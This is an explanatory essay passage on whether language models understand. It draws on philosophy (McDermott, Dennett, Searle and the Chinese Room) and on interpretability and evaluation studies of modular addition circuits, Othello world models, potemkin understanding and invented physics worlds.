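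Names can mislead the researchers themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. A programmer who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to show. McDermott recommended calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince people that G0034 does some part of understanding. He also thought the General Problem Solver, a famous program of the 1950s, should have been named after its method, with a name such as "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

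The circuit account also uses hopeful names. Olsson and colleagues named induction heads after inductive reasoning, in which people expect a pattern to continue. But they define the heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens, so someone could call one G0034, run the same test and get the same result. Renaming the spins in the tipping formula would also leave its predictions unchanged, whereas "information mass" has almost no content beyond its name.

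## Understanding: what a physical description leaves open

If you understand the tides, you can probably say when the water will be high tomorrow. You may also know that it rises because the moon pulls harder on the near side of the earth than on the far side, so a closer moon would mean higher tides. The word "tide" also means something to you, perhaps because you remember cold water around your ankles.

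In people, competence, an internal model and meaning mostly go together, but a machine can have one without the others. In the 1870s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, built a machine that predicted tides by adding up cosine curves with wheels and pulleys. It was competent, since it gave good answers for new dates. Nobody thinks that tides meant anything to the machine, and it had no internal model of why they happen, so its users would have had to work out new settings themselves to find out what a closer moon would do.

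Arguments about language models often switch between treating understanding as competence, as having an internal model, and as meaning or experience for the system itself. Wang defines understanding as deducing the principles that generate data, which requires an internal model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) also starts from the idea that understanding consists in grasping connections. Other philosophers care mainly about whether words mean anything to the machine.

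### Two arguments from physics

Physics can seem to show that language models understand:

1. The text that a model generates is a solution, as an orbit is a solution to an equation of motion.
2. A solution expresses the law that it obeys.
3. A system that produces expressions of a law has grasped the law.
4. So a language model has grasped the laws of language, or of the world that language describes.

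Wang makes the comparison in step 1 but does not draw the conclusion.

The argument uses "law" in two senses. The text obeys the model's own rule for picking tokens, which nonsense can also do, but the laws in the conclusion are those of grammar, gravity and the like. Step 3 fails even when only one law is involved. A planet's path obeys the law of gravity, but the planet doesn't understand anything. The network that forecast orbits without yielding Newton's law showed that predicting the path isn't enough for understanding either.

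Physics can also seem to show that language models do not understand:

1. A language model does only what its equations determine.
2. A falling stone does only what its equations determine.
3. A stone understands nothing.
4. So a language model understands nothing.

This doesn't follow, because two things can share one property and differ in others. The argument needs a further premise, that nothing can understand if equations govern everything it does. But a brain's atoms obey the same physics as the stone's, so by that premise people wouldn't understand anything either. Someone could reply that physics doesn't fully govern human minds. The equations would then no longer be enough to support the argument, which would also have to show that minds have something extra and that models lack it.

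The stone also has no part that stands for g, the acceleration due to gravity in the formula for its fall time, t = √(2h/g). On Earth, g is about 10 metres per second squared, so the stone takes about 2 seconds to fall 20 metres. A calculator programmed with this formula has a memory cell that stands for g. If you change the number in that cell to 1.6, the value for the moon, the calculator gives the right lunar time for every height, including 5 seconds for 20 metres. The stone itself would have to be on the moon to take 5 seconds to fall that far.

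The stone and the calculator are both physical objects, but the calculator represents the law of fall, while the stone merely obeys it. Representing the law doesn't mean that the calculator understands physics. But knowing only that an object follows equations isn't enough to tell whether it represents a law or merely obeys one.

### Stances and levels

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, you assume it works as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, you treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals and ask what such an agent would do.

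All three can apply to a chatbot asked for the capital of Australia. A physicist could in principle calculate the voltages in the chips. A programmer could work through the layers and find that "Canberra" has the highest logit. A user could expect "Canberra" by treating the chatbot as someone who knows the answer and wants to help. The physicist could complete the calculation without referring to Australia, and the user's prediction would still be right.

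Dennett thought that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, there is no further question whether it really has beliefs. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejects this basis for attributing minds to machines. People say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, but Searle considers this a metaphor that comes naturally because our tools are extensions of our purposes. The dispute is over whether such descriptions are literally true, and more facts about a machine's voltages wouldn't settle it.

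The neuroscientist David Marr made a related distinction in *Vision* (1982) between what a system computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and what physical parts carry them out. For example, a cash register adds prices, and it can do so in decimal or binary digits, with gears or transistors.

A small transformer that Beckmann and Queloz discuss shows why the representations and steps matter. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network soon memorized the training examples, so it got those right but failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it got nearly all the others right too.

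By then the network had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle, where 113 steps make a full turn. Adding two numbers means turning twice, and the remainder takes care of itself. For numbers a and b, a candidate answer c gets a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is how many times faster than the basic circle the angle turns. The network adds up the scores for five values of k. The table shows why one is not enough, using three values chosen for illustration.

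| Candidate for 55 + 71 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 2.4 |
| 69 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.8 |

With k = 1 alone, 14 scores almost as high as the correct answer, 13, and with k = 2 alone, so does 69. Only 13 gets the full score on every circle.

Nanda and colleagues switched off this circuit, and then everything except the circuit, at different points in training. They found that it had formed while the network still relied on memorized answers. Training penalized large weights, which eventually removed those answers and left the network relying on the circuit. The network's architecture and its formulas for attention and softmax stayed the same throughout, so nobody could tell from those formulas whether it had memorized a table or learned to add.

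### Editing what a model represents

Finding information in a network's hidden states isn't enough to show that the network represents anything. Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection based on climate simulations. A program could locate jet streams in a simulation's numbers even if the simulation has no variable for them, but nobody would conclude from this that the simulation understands jet streams.

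Researchers therefore also change the representation to see how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states of Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. The direction reached its highest values only for that bridge. When Anthropic fixed its activity at ten times the normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the direction affects the output, but it may do so only by making the model talk about the bridge.

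An experiment with Othello is more convincing because the model's altered behaviour was correct for the altered board. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves and found that they could read the contents of each square from its hidden states, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they changed a disc from black to white in the hidden states, the model proposed moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

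This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone could also edit the winds in a climate simulation and the simulated weather would change too. But Nanda and colleagues found that the Othello network stores the board in a much simpler form than it could have. Each square has its own directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty", much as a player would think of the board.

The internal board has limits. Nanda and colleagues found that the network relied on it less towards the end of a game. Other researchers found that the network also uses narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only after a disc lands on A4. This fits the results of Vafa and colleagues, whose Othello network nearly always made legal moves but often failed to apply the full board to a new task.

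Beckmann and Queloz find the same "motley mix" of mechanisms in large models. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. In another case, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles an argument's logical form, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if one of its premises is that all vegetations are institutions.

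Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models have several forms of understanding, from concepts such as the bridge, through facts such as the state of a board, to principles such as the addition rule. Their clearest example of a principle comes from a one-layer network that only did addition. They warn that you can't tell from a correct answer which mechanism produced it. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people are better at overriding them in favour of a few general principles.

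### Open problems and invented worlds

By late 2026, AI systems have solved many open problems in mathematics, including some of the most famous. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) mentions an early case from May 2026, when a model at OpenAI found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Such results show that models are competent on new cases in mathematics, since memory alone can't explain answers that nobody had written down. A proof fails if a single step misuses a definition, so a long correct proof is good evidence that the model can use its concepts consistently, at least within that proof.

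Zhang points out that such problems come with an established theory, and wanted to know what models do when the rules themselves are unfamiliar. The test used three imaginary worlds:

| World | Rule | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A push sets an object's speed, not its acceleration | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | Heavier things fall faster, and a cart stops when nobody pushes it | 6 of 15 |
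| Decay World | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 15 |

In each world, a model received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language. It had to find the rules, restate them so that others could apply them, predict new cases and then check its own work. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had five attempts each. Newer models have since replaced all three.

In the F = mv world, three of the nine failures were due only to badly organized rules. GPT-5.5 got the physics right every time, while Gemini usually reverted to ordinary physics, in which a push produces acceleration.

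In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions about new cases. They never got the direction of a change wrong, and 37 of the numbers were right. In the other 23, their answers typically followed from assuming that a hidden energy shrank by 1% a second. That contradicts one of the observations, in which a spring's swing shrank by 1% a second, from 10 centimetres to 3.7 in 100 seconds (10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰). A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy had shrunk by 1% a second, the swing would still have been about 6 centimetres.

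The models also overlooked their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 attempts that contained an error of substance, the self-check reported none.

Zhang's standard was strict, since one wrong number or one banned word, such as "energy", could make a whole attempt fail. Zhang also did not test people, who might revert to familiar physics too. But the wrong numbers show that a model can state an unfamiliar rule and then calculate with a familiar one.

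### Right definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar gap in the use of ordinary concepts. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. They call a model's understanding "potemkin", after the fake villages of legend, if the model answers those questions correctly but misapplies the concept. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't.

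In a test of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that required producing or editing an example of it. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given, compared with the half expected from guessing.

In another test, models judged examples they had just produced. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about a third of the time, but OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, so their comparison with people relies on argument and examples. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates may not apply to the models that now solve open problems.

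### The Chinese Room

None of these tests shows whether words mean anything to the model. Searle argued that running a program can never be enough to make words mean something to the machine running it. His original target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't in the story.

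Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English instructions for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the instructions to pass symbols back. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about a story as well as a native speaker would. The instructions are a program, and Searle has run it without understanding a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

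Searle's argument does not rely on the premise that made the argument about the stone fail. He thinks that brains are machines and that their causal powers produce understanding. In his view, another machine with equivalent powers could also understand, but a program alone can't give a machine those powers.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like a processor in a computer, but the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

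The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a further reply, that the running program might create a separate mind. In a later version of the story, Searle passes out a Chinese answer that gives blue as a favourite colour. The philosopher David Cole argues that such answers don't express Searle's own beliefs or memories, so if anyone understands the conversation, it is someone else, and Searle's ignorance is no evidence against that. John Haugeland objects that Searle confuses the mind with whoever carries out its steps. The physicist Roger Penrose sides with Searle and finds it implausible that a person following instructions could create a disembodied understanding without ever noticing it. Cole's reply weakens Searle's argument but gives no positive reason to think the second mind exists.

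Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They would give it a body with cameras and arms, so that it could connect the word "hamburger" with things it sees and handles. Searle answered that a camera would only send more symbols into the room.

Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, so a simulation of understanding need not understand. But some simulations produce the real thing. A simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated mathematician's valid proof is a valid proof. Simulating competence likewise produces competence. The two sides disagree about whether the same is true of meaning and experience. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, in neurons or in silicon, while Searle holds that it depends on what brains physically do.

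A likeness to physics wouldn't help either side of the debate over whether language models understand. Searle would dismiss even a perfect match between a model's equations and a brain's, because equations capture only the form of what happens. Functionalists would care about that match, but not about a match with a magnet or an orbit. Svozil raises the Chinese Room before analysing the geometry of language models and deliberately leaves it unanswered.

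Some critics reply that we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, and should treat machines the same way. However, a language model's descriptions of what it feels or what words mean to it are unusually weak evidence. Its training text is full of people describing these things, so it could produce such descriptions whether or not it has any experience.
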